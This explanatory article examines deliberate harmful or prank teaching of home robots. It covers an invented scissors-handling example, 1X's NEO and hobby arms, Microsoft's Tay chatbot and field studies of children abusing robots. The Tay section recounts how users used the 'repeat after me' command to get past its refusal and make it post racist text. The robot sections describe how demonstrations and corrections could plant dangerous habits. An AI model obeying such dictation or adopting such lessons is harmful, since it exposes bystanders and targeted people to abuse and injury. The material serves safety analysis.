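# Deliberately harmful, prank or abusive teaching of personal robots by owners and children

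## How owners teach personal robots, and what counts as harmful teaching

A personal robot is one that a person or household keeps and can instruct. Some models also learn from the people around them, who can show the robot a movement, correct it, praise it or tell it what they like. Engineers want robots to learn this way because no manufacturer can prepare a robot for every home. But it also lets an owner, guest or child teach the robot something dangerous, cruel or obscene. Harmful teaching means deliberately teaching a robot behaviour that the teacher knows to be dangerous, abusive or antisocial, even as a prank.

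In this invented example, a family keeps a small robot arm on the kitchen counter. The ten-year-old daughter, who knows how to pass scissors safely, closes the gripper around the handles and guides the arm by hand until the points stop just short of her brother's palm. She does this twenty times. When the arm starts to turn the handles outward, as her mother taught it, she twists the wrist back. She says "good robot" whenever the blades come first, and finally tells the arm to remember that her brother likes his scissors that way. The next morning her father asks for the scissors and holds out his hand without looking up, so he could be cut if the arm passes them blades first.

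### Four channels

The girl's guided movements were demonstrations, which are recorded examples of a person doing a task that the robot learns to copy. MIT AeroAstro's *New tool gives anyone the ability to train a robot* lists three common ways to give one: steer the robot by remote control, move its arm by hand, or do the task oneself while the robot's sensors track the movement. Engineers at MIT built a handheld attachment that works for all three. It carries a camera, markers that track its position, and sensors that measure the force it applies. Most demonstrations consist of similar data, with positions, images and sometimes forces recorded in time order. One complete attempt is called an episode. The girl recorded twenty episodes that each end with a blade near a palm, and the recordings don't show why she guided the robot that way.

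Recording affects the robot's behavior only once somebody runs the training program, which adjusts the policy (the learned rule by which the robot chooses its next action from what it senses). The lesson then lasts until someone retrains the policy or restores an older copy. Even after that, the next round of training brings the lesson back if the twenty episodes are still in the training folder.

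When the girl twisted the robot's wrist, she gave a correction, an intervention that changes what the robot is doing. Its lasting effect depends on the robot's design. A simple arm yields to her hand and keeps no record, so the correction is gone when the task ends. An arm that learns from corrections records its sensor readings, the movement it was making and the movement she imposed. It may add this record to the demonstrations used in a later round of training, and the correction then lasts as long as those demonstrations are kept. Other designs update a running estimate of what the user wants, so the robot can learn from the correction before the task ends.

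"Good robot" is evaluative feedback, meaning praise or blame that the robot treats as a score for what it just did. People praise a little late, so the robot has to store the score with its actions from the last few seconds and work out which movement the score was for. The scores then update an estimate of how good an action is in a given situation, and the policy shifts toward the better actions. The effect persists, though the mother's scolding next week will lower the same estimate. Unlike demonstration, praise can only strengthen something the robot already does now and then, so the girl had to show the trick before she could reward it.

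The girl's last lesson was the sentence about her brother. A robot with a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, can save the sentence as a written note and feed it back to the model whenever the brother comes up again, without changing the policy. The note takes effect at once and lasts until someone deletes or overwrites it. A parent who can open the list of notes can read it, whereas nobody can read a trained policy. How much damage a note can do depends on how much the language model's output controls the arm. If the robot uses the model only for conversation, the note may make it say something odd about scissors but won't affect how the arm moves.

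### What a buyer could teach in late 2026

The American company 1X, which makes the home humanoid robot NEO, keeps most of the robot's teaching under its own control. NEO is 168 centimetres tall, weighs 30 kilograms and costs $20,000, or $499 a month. On its order page, *NEO*, the company promises early owners "basic autonomy" that grows over time. According to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*, a task longer than about 30 seconds is probably too much for the robot alone.

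For anything harder, the owner books a session in what 1X calls Expert Mode. According to the Czech technology site SMARTmania, the expert, a 1X employee in the United States, wears a virtual-reality headset, sees the room through the cameras in the robot's head and moves its arms. The owner sets the time and has to let the expert in, by voice or in the app. Lights around the robot's ears change colour while the expert is connected, and according to BGR the owner can end the session at any moment. The session completes the chore and produces training data, so NEO should need less help the next time.

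In Expert Mode, the owner chooses the lesson and a 1X employee teaches it remotely. A child who wanted NEO to hand over scissors blade first would have to persuade an adult employee to demonstrate it. That probably stops crude lessons, but a harmful chore could still get through if it looks innocent to someone in another city. The scissors example may never arise, because Bernt Børnich, who founded and runs 1X, has said that NEO cannot pick up hot, heavy or sharp things, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. SMARTmania reports that 1X also blocks all cooking at the start.

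NEO has a second way in, and no employee stands in it. 1X advertises that owners can pilot the robot themselves "from anywhere in the world" with the mobile app and a VR device. The company says that NEO learns from its experts. It makes no such claim for the owner's piloting, and the difference matters a good deal. If the owner's movements go into training, every owner with a headset can give demonstrations. If they do not, an owner who steers NEO into mischief is working a puppet, and the mischief stops when the headset comes off. (It may still hurt somebody.)

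Every NEO owner would be able to teach the robot by speech from the first day. The launch announcement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), describes a memory that lets NEO recall earlier conversations and adapt its responses over time. Its examples are birthdays, grocery lists and progress in language lessons. It does not claim that a remembered preference changes how the robot handles objects, so by 1X's description, teaching by speech mostly affects what NEO says.

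Lessons taught to NEO in one home can reach robots in other homes. SMARTmania reports that each session with an expert improves the base model on which NEO runs. Børnich has called this a "social contract" in which anyone who buys the robot in 2026 accepts that 1X needs data from the home. In answers to common questions quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025), 1X promises that customers can always opt out, and the robot is supposed to work without sharing data. Opting out also keeps a household's bad lessons out of the shared model, though 1X does not mention this. Kathleen McGee, a technology lawyer, told TechRadar that once data has been used for training, the training is "virtually impossible to completely unwind." She was speaking of privacy, but a bad lesson in a shared model poses much the same problem. 1X could restore an older copy,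 but it would lose everything the model had learned since.

The published rules barely cover how owners teach personal robots. 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025) deals with website visitors and does not list camera footage or movement data from a robot. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) restrict NEO to personal, domestic use and forbid resale. They do not limit what a buyer may teach the robot, and they leave further conditions to terms of sale shown at purchase.

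Probably no customer had a NEO to teach. 1X (2026) announced full-scale production at its factory in Hayward, California, in April 2026, with the first robots going to its own laboratory and to internal home tests, and customer shipments planned for later in the year. The company said it had sold its first year's output, over 10,000 robots, in five days, though SMARTmania points out that buyers had paid only a refundable $200 deposit. SMARTmania also reports that employees received robots from the first weeks of production to try at home, and that some American customers could expect theirs before the end of 2026. On 3 November, *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (Koetsier, 2026) still called NEO "upcoming". Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* treats the delivery dates as company plans, which seems right.

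Other makers hope to sell robots that need less teaching in the home. Figure, a Californian rival, tested its humanoids in 30 homes where they had received no training, on chores such as folding towels and making beds. They completed 56 per cent of the trials, against 9 per cent for a model that had not trained on Figure's dataset of human behaviour, according to company figures reported by Market Business News. The results suggest that owners may one day have fewer basic skills to teach, though somebody would still have to teach the robots the chores they fail.

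A hobbyist can already teach a robot arm alone. The SO-101 is an open design for a small arm that people build from printed parts and hobby motors for a few hundred dollars. The usual set has two arms, and when the owner moves one by hand, the other copies it. LeRobot, a free software library from the company Hugging Face, saves the camera pictures and joint positions as episodes. The owner then uses these to train a policy on a home or rented computer. No expert watches, and nobody outside the house has to approve the task. The arm in the invented case is much more like this kit than like NEO. The SO-101 is light and weak, which limits the harm that bad teaching can cause, but scissors can injure someone even with little force.

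### Ordinary people as teachers

Most of what researchers know about people teaching robots comes from laboratories, with an experimenter in the room. The MIT engineers took their attachment to a manufacturing centre, where volunteers taught an arm to press pegs into holes and to mould a dough-like material. MIT AeroAstro reports that the volunteers generally preferred to do the task themselves with the detached tool. They were all manufacturing experts, so their preferences may not apply to people teaching robots at home.

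In *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment*, Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues plan to study how people who look after older adults teach robots. They will recruit care providers, including nurses, therapists, relatives and neighbours, who have no background in robotics or computer science. Participants will teach a pair of robot arms in a house on the Georgia Tech campus over up to three visits. The paper describes the study design but has no results, so it doesn't yet show how well care providers teach or what mistakes they make.

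In the study by Moorman and colleagues, participants teach the robot by moving its arms by hand, and on the last visit they invent their own tasks. The dataset will include the paths of the joints and grippers, the teacher's voice, video from the teacher's viewpoint and from outside, and a 3D scan of the objects. Moorman and colleagues chose a learning method that needs few demonstrations and trains quickly, which would help a prankster as much as a busy nurse.

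A language-based module also helps the teacher by giving feedback on whether their plan of small skills will carry over to later tasks, and the teacher can watch the robot replay what it has learned, either in reality or in augmented reality. As the paper describes them, neither form of help addresses whether the task is a good idea. The girl's lesson with the scissors could get excellent feedback because it is simple, consistent and easy to transfer to other blades.

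In one of their planned measurements, Moorman and colleagues will take the absolute difference between how well a teacher thinks the robot performs and how well it actually performs. This is relevant to telling malice from incompetence, because a teacher with a large difference does not know what he or she has taught, and harmful teaching, as defined above, requires that knowledge.

### The edges of the definition

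Suppose the father had taught the arm instead. He shows it how to fetch scissors and closes the gripper on the handles because they are easier to grip, which leaves the blades pointing at whoever receives them. He records twenty episodes much like his daughter's, and the resulting policy may be indistinguishable from hers. This is clumsy teaching, because he meant well but the behaviour came out badly. The two cases differ only in what the teacher knew and intended, and the recordings contain neither. A four-year-old who does not understand that blades are dangerous is also teaching clumsily, even if she giggles throughout.

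Robot abuse means hitting, blocking, insulting or damaging a robot, whether or not the robot learns from it. Someone who kicks a delivery robot on the pavement, for example, abuses it without teaching it anything. Abuse and harmful teaching can overlap in a home, since a robot arm that treats every push as a correction will also treat a shove as one. The shove counts as harmful teaching only if the person knows the robot learns from shoves and wants the result.

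A single harmful command does not change how a robot behaves later. If a guest tells a robot to throw a cup at the cat and it does, the guest has misused the robot but has not taught it anything. A practical test is to have another person ask for something ordinary a day later and see whether the robot's response has changed. A command can also teach if it is worded as a standing rule and the robot keeps it in memory, as with "throw a cup whenever the cat comes in".

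Single commands may matter more as robots need less teaching. 1X's World Model, presented in January 2026, generates a short video of a requested task and converts it into movements, so NEO can attempt tasks nobody has shown it. At first, five seconds of movement took twelve seconds to compute, according to SMARTmania. A user of such a system could prompt a new, harmful movement with one sentence, without teaching the robot anything.

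In an accident in June 2026, a Unitree G1 humanoid robot performed a spin kick at a public show in Xinjiang, China, and hit a child in the stomach. The child doubled over and fell but was not seriously injured (Prada, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*). Prada gives no cause and does not mention any user teaching the robot. According to the article's subheading, engineers declared that the robot worked "as intended", but the text names no engineer and gives no evidence for the claim.

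Somebody presumably added the kick to the robot's repertoire, and on an empty stage a kick is an ordinary trick. This would be harmful teaching only if that person intended the kick to hit a bystander or knew that it would. Nothing in Prada's account suggests either. It seems to describe an accident at a show, where a crowd of children stood too close to a robot weighing about 70 pounds.

### Who teaches harm, and what they want

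People who deliberately teach robots harmful behavior have different motives. The division below is based on inferences about those motives, and field studies of children with robots provide stronger evidence for some of it.

- A curious child wants to see what happens. The girl knows the rule about scissors and would like to find out whether the robot will break it. She may lose interest once it has.
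- A prankster wants an audience. The lesson has to surface at the right moment and in front of the right person, and the prankster usually expects nobody to get badly hurt. That expectation is a guess about a machine.
- Someone who tests limits wants to know what the robot will refuse. The bad behaviour is only a means of finding out, so this person has little use for it afterwards, and may report it to the maker or post it online. If the tester forgets to remove the lesson, the household is no better off than after a prank.
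- A hostile owner wants the behaviour itself, for instance a robot that frightens a partner or keeps a lodger out of the kitchen. This teacher controls the account, the stored notes and the training, and can put a lesson back after someone else has removed it.
- A person who aims at a third party wants harm to reach someone else with the robot in between. A departing flatmate might leave a lesson behind for whoever stays. Such a teacher has the strongest reason to keep the lesson hidden, because much of the appeal lies in being able to call the result a malfunction.

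It is much less clear how far any of them has gone with a physical robot at home. Neither 1X nor the press accounts of NEO describe an owner who taught it to do harm, but the early robots went to the company's laboratory and its employees, so there were hardly any owners. The lack of reports is therefore not evidence that owners will behave well. It is also irrelevant to people who build and train their own robot arms, since they can record twenty training episodes with a pair of scissors without any company's permission.

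## Microsoft's Tay chatbot and what its users taught it

Microsoft's Tay, a chatbot rather than a robot, is the best-known case of people deliberately spoiling a machine that was meant to learn from them. Microsoft released Tay on Wednesday 23 March 2016 and withdrew it about 16 hours later, after it had posted racist and abusive messages in front of tens of thousands of followers. Many users tried to teach Tay the worst things they knew, and people often cite it as proof that users will do this to a machine. It is much harder to establish whether Tay learned any of it, and the answer affects how far the case applies to household robots.

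### What happened in March 2016

Microsoft gave Tay the manner of a 19-year-old American girl and aimed it at Americans aged 18 to 24 on Twitter and the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe. The company wanted to study "conversational understanding" and told users that Tay would get smarter the more they talked to it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016), the program was supposed to analyse the tweets people sent it and work their language into its own. Microsoft had already built Tay on public data, and The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) reported that the company claimed to have cleaned and filtered this data.

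Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student at George Mason University, reconstructed Tay's first day on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). A thread about Tay opened at 11:00 on /pol/, a section of the message board 4chan whose users like to provoke people. For nearly six hours they goaded the bot more or less at random, which amused them but, in Thomas's reading, did it no lasting damage. At about 16:50, a Twitter user discovered that the words "repeat after me" made Tay post whatever the user typed next. Five minutes later, someone had posted instructions on 4chan, with an example showing that the trick worked.

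Tay also had a picture game, in which it circled a face in a photograph and posted a message over it. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* shows users playing the game with Donald Trump's face and then with Hitler's. Within a day of its launch, Tay had posted praise of Hitler, Holocaust denial and insults against real people, including the game developer Zoë Quinn.

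Tay signed off shortly after midnight. It had sent more than 96,000 tweets, roughly 6,000 an hour. MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016) put Tay's Twitter following at over 50,000. Microsoft deleted many of the offensive tweets and, according to Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk*, blocked users who had prompted them. Peter Lee, the company's head of research, apologised that Friday.

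The following Wednesday, 30 March, Tay came back by mistake. It began tweeting at about 8 a.m. GMT, according to Silicon UK's *Microsoft’s Malfunctioning Chatbot Briefly Returns To Twitter*, and mostly repeated "You are too fast, please take a rest". It also boasted about smoking cannabis in front of the police. Microsoft took it down again and told the press that it had inadvertently activated Tay during a test. Meyer (2016), in *Microsoft’s Tay ‘AI’ Bot Returns, Disastrously*, noted that it posted no racism this time. That shows little, since Microsoft had had most of a week to change the program.

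### Repetition, steering and learning

Reporters used the word "taught" in three senses. In the first, users got Tay to repeat a sentence on request. In the second, they steered a conversation until Tay composed something offensive of its own. In the third, their messages changed the program, so that it later gave racist replies to strangers who had not provoked it. Only the third involves the lasting change that harmful teaching of a robot requires. The public record contains many examples of repetition and some of steering, but almost nothing that demonstrates a lasting change.

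The Verge searched Tay's tweets and found that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had dictated. In flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016), Davi Ottenheimer says he analysed tens of thousands of tweets and that dictation was almost always the cause. Users would screenshot Tay's reply without the request above it, so that the remark seemed unprompted. Ottenheimer published only a small, non-random sample, so his "almost always" is hard to check.

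Business Insider's *Microsoft's genocidal AI chatbot is broken again* says that users had requested some of the racist tweets, but far from all of them. Thomas had objected to an earlier article from the same outlet because its pictures seemed to come from the trolls' own posts rather than from complete threads. A cropped picture doesn't show whether a user had told Tay to "repeat after me" just before the tweet.

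BuzzFeed News describes an exchange in which a user tried to draw an anti-Semitic remark out of Tay, and Tay replied that it was not one to comment on such issues. The user then got the remark by using the "repeat after me" command. So Tay had at least some protection on text it composed, but the user could get round it by dictating. Thomas thinks a programmer wrote the command as a fixed rule, perhaps for early testing, and that nobody removed it. He later traced it to ALICE, an older open-source chatbot whose rule files contain similar commands. This explanation is a good guess, but not the "scientific proof" Ottenheimer calls it, because Thomas had no access to Tay's code.

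Ethics Unwrapped's *AI & Trust* gives a clear example of a user steering Tay. The user suggested that Jews had "prolly" carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Tay soon posted the same claim as fact. Other offensive replies took hardly any steering. Asked in the middle of a dull chat whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that he "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Thomas explains this as an ordinary error, in which the program strings together words that are related in its source text without grasping how. When a reporter for MIT Technology Review teased Tay about its taste in pop music, it replied with a remark about rape. Replies like these could as easily have come from the text Microsoft started with as from that day's users.

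There is much less evidence that Tay changed permanently. BuzzFeed News asserts that the program absorbed the hate speech and began producing it unprompted, but in many of the article's most glaring examples, users had told Tay to "repeat after me". Thomas at first made the same claim, then withdrew it in an update when he could find no dictated phrase that Tay had later reused. The Verge found that within 15 hours Tay had called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer" and had also posted "i love feminism now". This inconsistency proves little. It might suggest that Tay hadn't adopted the trolls' opinions, but a program learning from everybody at once might also contradict itself.

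Comparing Tay's replies to ordinary users before and after the attack could show whether it learned from the attack. So could asking the same questions of copies of the program from Wednesday morning and from midnight. Microsoft has apparently published neither the replies nor the copies, nor any technical account of the failure. Its two statements to the press do not resolve the question. In one, which The Verge reprinted, the company linked the inappropriate replies to Tay's learning. In the other, which Quartz printed in full, it blamed users who abused Tay's "commenting skills", which would not require Tay to learn anything.

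A chatbot can certainly pick up lasting bad habits from a user. Thomas quotes a developer whose own bot turned "casually racist" a day or two after he switched it on. The logs led him to a single vitriolic user, and months later the bot still came out with a racist remark now and then. It is an unverified anecdote from an internet forum, though as an example of harmful teaching it is better than Tay. (Researchers have since tested learning from hostile chatbot users under controlled conditions.)

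### Whether Microsoft should have expected it

In Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Lee wrote that the company had built in a lot of filtering, run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested Tay under varied conditions. He blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability, which he did not name. He wrote that Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made a critical oversight for this one, and that it took full responsibility for not foreseeing it. "Coordinated" fairly describes what happened after the instructions were posted on 4chan, but it fits the random goading of the first hours less well and does not fit the reporter's joke about pop music.

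Critics replied that anyone could have foreseen the abuse. Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, recalled that pranksters had got a Coca-Cola bot to post lines from *Mein Kampf* in 2015. According to a later retrospective in the AI Incident Database, Quinn wrote that designers have "failed" if they don't ask how someone could use their product to hurt people. The technology analyst Azeem Azhar wanted a list of words, such as "genocide", that Tay would refuse to discuss. Thomas blamed poor quality control, saying that an ordinary check before release should have caught the repeat command.

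Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) made the fullest case in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*. They write about learning software, meaning any software that changes its own program in response to its interactions. An ordinary program's code stays fixed after release, so somebody on the team understands it well enough to trace a fault to its source. Learning software keeps changing after release, so probably nobody on the team has that understanding, and its developers cannot be confident of how it will behave. Developers may fail to predict a particular attack, but they should expect behaviour they did not predict and guard against it beforehand. Miller and his colleagues write that "ignorance of a program's future behavior is no excuse". On this argument, it hardly matters that Lee's team did not foresee this particular attack.

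Miller and colleagues ask for four things:

- a controlled setting for the first period of learning
- better law and regulation, with outside review of the kind universities apply to experiments on people
- candour about what the developers do not know
- more testing, more filtering and longer delays before the public meets the product

They also argue that people at Microsoft should have monitored Tay's output and stopped the offensive tweets before anyone saw them. The attackers would then have had no audience, and they would not have known whether the attack had worked. Tay averaged 6,000 tweets an hour. A person who spends five seconds on each tweet can read 720 an hour, so Microsoft could have kept up with the average flow by having nine people read at a time, which it could have afforded.

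The paper's weak point is its assumption that Tay went wrong because it learned. If most of the damage came from users dictating text that Tay repeated under a fixed rule, a program that never learned anything would have failed in the same way, and Tay is a poor illustration of the special danger of learning software. This doesn't excuse Microsoft, because anyone could guess how strangers would misuse a program that repeats their words to 50,000 followers.

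### XiaoIce

Lee's post also mentioned XiaoIce, a similar chatbot that Microsoft had released in China in 2014. He wrote that it delighted its roughly 40 million users. BuzzFeed News reported that Microsoft had also released a similar bot in Japan and had seen nothing like the Tay affair in either country. This contrast might suggest, though it doesn't prove, that the American users were nastier and that the users made the difference.

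Tay and XiaoIce also differed in too many other ways for a clean comparison. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* quotes Peter Bright of Ars Technica, who suspected that Chinese censorship protected XiaoIce, because censors would delete any message that tried to teach it about the Tiananmen Square massacre and users who fear for their accounts hold back anyway. Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls* (2017) speculates much the same. Bright presents his explanation as an intuition, and nobody seems to have tested it.

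The audience may matter just as much. The New York Times had described young Chinese people messaging XiaoIce on their phones about a broken heart or a lost job. Many of Tay's replies appeared publicly on Twitter, where a troll could show them off, and a prankster gains much less from an obscenity that nobody else sees. It is also unclear whether XiaoIce would have repeated dictated text at all. The comparison cannot show that the users caused the different outcomes, because the censors, the audience and perhaps the program differed too.

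Zo is a somewhat better comparison. Microsoft released it in December 2016 as Tay's English-language successor, and it remained active on social networks until 2019. Zo refused to discuss politics or religion and left the conversation if the user kept pressing. Its users were presumably much like Tay's, so its longer life suggests that design mattered a good deal. The evidence is still rough, because Zo started on Kik, where fewer people were watching.

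### From a public chatbot to a robot at home

Nobody has repeated the Tay affair with home robots, so any lessons for them are inferred. The most applicable one comes from the user who was refused a remark and then dictated it instead. Similarly, a kitchen robot arm might refuse a spoken request to pass scissors blade first but still reproduce the movement after a child has guided its gripper through it. A maker who checks only the actions the robot generates itself will miss harmful ones that it copies.

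A robot arm that trains on its owner's demonstrations is worse off than Tay, because the training changes how it behaves afterward. As far as anyone has shown, a sentence dictated to Tay produced one tweet and did not affect later ones. The popular story that Tay became offensive by learning from its users describes such a robot better than it describes Tay.

Azhar's list of forbidden words has no obvious equivalent for a robot's movements. Turning the wrist before handing something over is harmless with a spoon but dangerous with scissors, and how dangerous depends on where the other person's hand is. A company also can't undo an injury the way Microsoft could delete Tay's tweets.

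Tay learned from a crowd of strangers, but most households have only a few people, who know one another. That should make it easier to find out who taught a robot something, but it is harder to do anything about it. Microsoft could block the users who had prompted Tay's worst tweets, but a manufacturer can't reasonably block an owner from his own robot. A robot with its own copy of the model also gets fewer good lessons to offset the bad ones. Twenty malicious messages would have been a tiny part of what people sent Tay in a day, while twenty episodes with scissors may be all the training a robot arm ever gets with scissors. Where many homes share one model, it again learns from many strangers, and one user could change the robot for everyone.

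Many people could also misteach their robots in the same way even if the robots don't share a model. Instructions for Tay's repeat trick appeared on 4chan five minutes after the trick was discovered. Instructions for misteaching a popular robot could spread as quickly, and each reader could try them at home, where the manufacturer wouldn't see the bad output. Microsoft stopped Tay by taking one program offline. If each robot ran its own copy, a company would have to reach every robot, and nobody could do that for the arms that hobbyists build themselves.

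Hiding the result from the attacker, as Miller and colleagues proposed, won't work when the attacker is standing next to the robot. Their more general point still applies to robots in the home. They named agents that control physical robots as a risky case as early as 2008, and since Tay no maker of a robot that learns from its owner can claim that nobody had thought of abuse.

Ottenheimer's advice to ask for the whole thread behind every shocking tweet also applies to videos of robots. A ten-second video of a robot waving a knife does not show whether someone taught it to do that, ordered it to or was steering it by remote control. Only a record of commands and lessons could show which, and most viewers will never see one.

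A few determined people in an audience of tens of thousands are enough to ruin a chatbot, so Tay's case doesn't show how common harmful teaching of personal robots would be, or how many families include someone who would do it.

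## Why children and adults abuse robots, and how children teach them

Nobody has counted the people who would teach a household robot to do harm. Researchers have spent many hours watching children block, insult and hit robots, and a few classroom sessions watching children teach them. These studies used real robots, mostly in public places, laboratories and schools. They suggest a plausible motive for harmful teaching and give some idea of when children act on that motive, but they include no recorded case of a child teaching a robot to do harm.

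### Robovie in the shopping mall

Dražen Brščić and three colleagues published the best-known study in 2015. They sent Robovie 2, a wheeled robot with a head and two arms, through a shopping complex in Osaka while an operator controlled it remotely. When someone stood in its way, Robovie politely asked the person to step aside, and if that failed, it went in the opposite direction. Kate Darling, who researches robot ethics, described the work in IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System*.

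Groups of children without an adult were the most eager to block the robot. Some went on to hit and kick it. One child called it "idiot" eight times, and a couple of times a child pounded its head with a bottle.

Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues, who worked with the same robot in the same mall, defined abuse more narrowly than this report, which counts a single kick. *Little Kids versus (slightly bigger) Robots* (Improbable Research, 2015) quotes them as counting only offences that children repeated frequently and that infringed on the robot's role or its human-like traits. Their list includes persistent blocking, bad language, kicking, punching, and bending the joints of the robot's arms and head.

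Brščić and his colleagues built a statistical model of when abuse happens. Children abused the robot mainly when they were in a group and no adult was near. The researchers combined the model with a simulator of how pedestrians move, so that the robot could predict abuse and leave before it started. The program estimates the risk from how long an encounter has lasted, how crowded the area is, and whether the people nearby are taller or shorter than 1.4 metres. When the risk is high, the robot heads for a busier spot or a taller person, so that an adult can step in. This reduced abuse in the mall.

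Nishiwaki, Brščić and Kanda (2024), in *Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse*, also point out that a robot can't do its main job while it is escaping or hiding. Escape would work poorly in a home. The kitchen arm in the invented scissors case stands on a counter, and a mobile robot can only look for a parent, who may be out. Height is also a rough test of age, since most twelve-year-olds are taller than 1.4 metres. Households can still use the finding behind the escape program, that children behaved worst when they were with friends and no adult was in sight.

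### What the children said

Over 13 days, Nomura and colleagues obtained usable interviews from 23 children aged five to nine who had seriously abused the robot, including by physical contact. Most had done it because they were curious about the robot's reactions or enjoyed abusing it. Nishiwaki and colleagues, who summarise the same interviews, list peer pressure as another common reason.

According to IEEE Spectrum, 74 per cent of the children described the robot as human-like and 13 per cent as machine-like, which works out at 17 and three children. Half believed that their behaviour was "stressful or painful" for it. Many of the children therefore carried on even though they thought the robot might mind.

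That result is striking but easy to overinterpret. Nomura's group interviewed only children who had abused the robot, so the interviews can't show whether the children who walked past thought differently. A six-year-old who calls a robot human-like may mean only that it has a head and talks. And when an adult asks a child who has just kicked a robot whether it hurt, the child may give whatever answer the adult seems to want.

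Keijsers and Bartneck (2018), in *Mindless Robots get Bullied*, found what looks like the opposite. Participants who attributed less of a mind to a virtual robot responded to it more aggressively. Both results can be true, because Keijsers and Bartneck compared people who saw more of a mind in the robot with people who saw less, and Nomura's group made no such comparison. The mall children may have seen Robovie as human-like and still hit it less than they would have hit something they saw as a machine. At most, their answers show that seeing a robot as human-like doesn't reliably prevent abuse.

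### How abuse escalates

Yamada, Kanda and Tomita (2023), in *Process of Escalating Robot Abuse in Children*, wanted to know how a child gets from noticing a robot to punching it. They began with nine children who had seriously abused one, and reconstructed what each had done from the first encounter until the child left. From these nine histories they drew a model with four stages, and for each stage they identified events that seemed to push a child into it:

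- Approach: other children are already around the robot.
- Mild abuse: the child sees another child abuse the robot mildly.
- Physical abuse: the child sees another child abuse it physically.
- Severe abuse: another child joins in, or others encourage the child to go on.

Yamada and her colleagues then tested the model on many more children. For the first three stages, they analysed 12 hours of observations covering 522 children who came into the area. For the last stage, they used 40 hours, which included 363 children who physically abused the robot, or about nine an hour. Each of the five events was associated with the behaviour it was supposed to encourage.

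A natural explanation for this is that children copy one another, which fits the peer pressure that some of the children in Nomura's study mentioned. But it isn't proof, because friends who arrive together may be equally rough and might reach each stage at about the same time without watching each other.

All five events are actions by other people, mostly other children, not by the robot. Yet the children in Nomura's study talked about wanting to see the robot's reactions. One possible explanation, which nobody has tested, is that curiosity about the robot leads a child to try something, and the people present then determine how far it goes. If so, a child alone with a robot at home would experiment but seldom reach the worst stage, though the same child might reach it with three friends at a sleepover.

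Yamada's group concluded that adults or robots should try to prevent the first abusive act by a single child, because abuse becomes very hard to stop once several children have joined in.

### Hiding and getting angry

Shelly is a robot tortoise that several children can play with at once by touching it. Ku, Choi and colleagues (2018) designed it to respond to abuse by pulling its head and limbs into its shell and stopping all interaction for a while. They report in *Designing Shelly* that this reduced abuse and kept the children engaged, provided that Shelly stayed hidden for an appropriate length of time.

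The length of time Shelly hid probably mattered because it had to be long enough for a child to miss the robot, but short enough that the child was still there when it came back. If the head pops out again at once, a child who hits Shelly loses almost no playing time and may hit it again to watch it hide. If Shelly stays inside for too long, the children get bored and leave, including those who did nothing wrong. That also stops the abuse, but it isn't a success if nobody plays with the robot.

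Nishiwaki and colleagues tested angry responses from the robot instead. They brought children aged seven to nine, one at a time, into a laboratory room that a Robovie was patrolling. A student helper stood in the robot's way, got the child to do the same, and then moved to a corner. Each child met the robot four times, and it wore a different hat and name tag each time. In one session it only repeated polite requests. In the other three it acted furious, quietly angry or scolding if the child kept blocking it.

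The 23 children with usable data blocked the polite robot 4.65 times on average and the furious one 2.91 times. Quiet anger and scolding did not reliably change the number of blocks. Even fury did not reliably reduce the total time children spent in the robot's way. The researchers suspect this was partly because a few children kept blocking it for very long periods whatever it did.

The robot's anger score rose by two points for every second a child blocked it and fell by half a point for every second without blocking. Mild anger started at 65 points and strong anger at 95, so a child had to block a calm robot for about 33 seconds to hear mild anger and about 48 seconds to hear strong anger. This rewards persistence in a child who wants to know what the robot will do next. In interviews afterwards, 13 of the 23 children expressed curiosity or amusement. One said the robot was scary, "but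 I wanted to hear what the robot would say".

The children also found a gap in the program within a few minutes. The robot treated only a person in front of it as an obstacle, so many children began walking close behind or beside it, where it never showed anger. One child remarked that a person would have objected. As far as anyone can tell, none of the children meant any harm. Children with a robot that learns at home would have months to find such gaps.

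The experiment is weaker evidence about motives because an adult helper had shown the children how to block the robot and invited them to try. Nishiwaki and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that children in public places often start after seeing a peer do it, and that most children ignored the helper once he had sat down. The experiment is better evidence of how children respond to an angry robot than of how many would bother a robot unprompted.

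### Adults

Adults will also mistreat robots, at least when someone asks them to. In *Exploring the abuse of robots*, Bartneck and Hu (2008) used a robot as the victim in a repeat of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which an experimenter tells participants to give another person electric shocks. Participants had fewer concerns about abusing the robot than people have about abusing a person. Obeying an experimenter is very different from kicking a robot on one's own initiative, so the result mainly suggests that people feel less restraint toward a robot.

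In *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality*, Strait, Contreras and Duarte Vela (2018) studied what people say to robots unprompted. They collected tweets addressed to Bina48 and Sophia, two humanoid robots with Twitter accounts. An assistant who did not know the research questions marked each tweet as abusive or not. Threats, racism and sexual remarks counted as abusive, and so did calling the robot stupid. For each robot, the researchers picked ten users who had sent an abusive tweet and ten who had not, and examined 50 other tweets by each user, 25 from before the tweet to the robot and 25 from after.

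Users who had abused a robot were also more abusive in their other tweets, 15 per cent of which were abusive on average, against 3 per cent among the rest. Strait and colleagues suggest that some of these users may have an antisocial personality that shows in everything they write, or that they may be ordinary people who were in a bad mood, since all 50 tweets came from around the same time.

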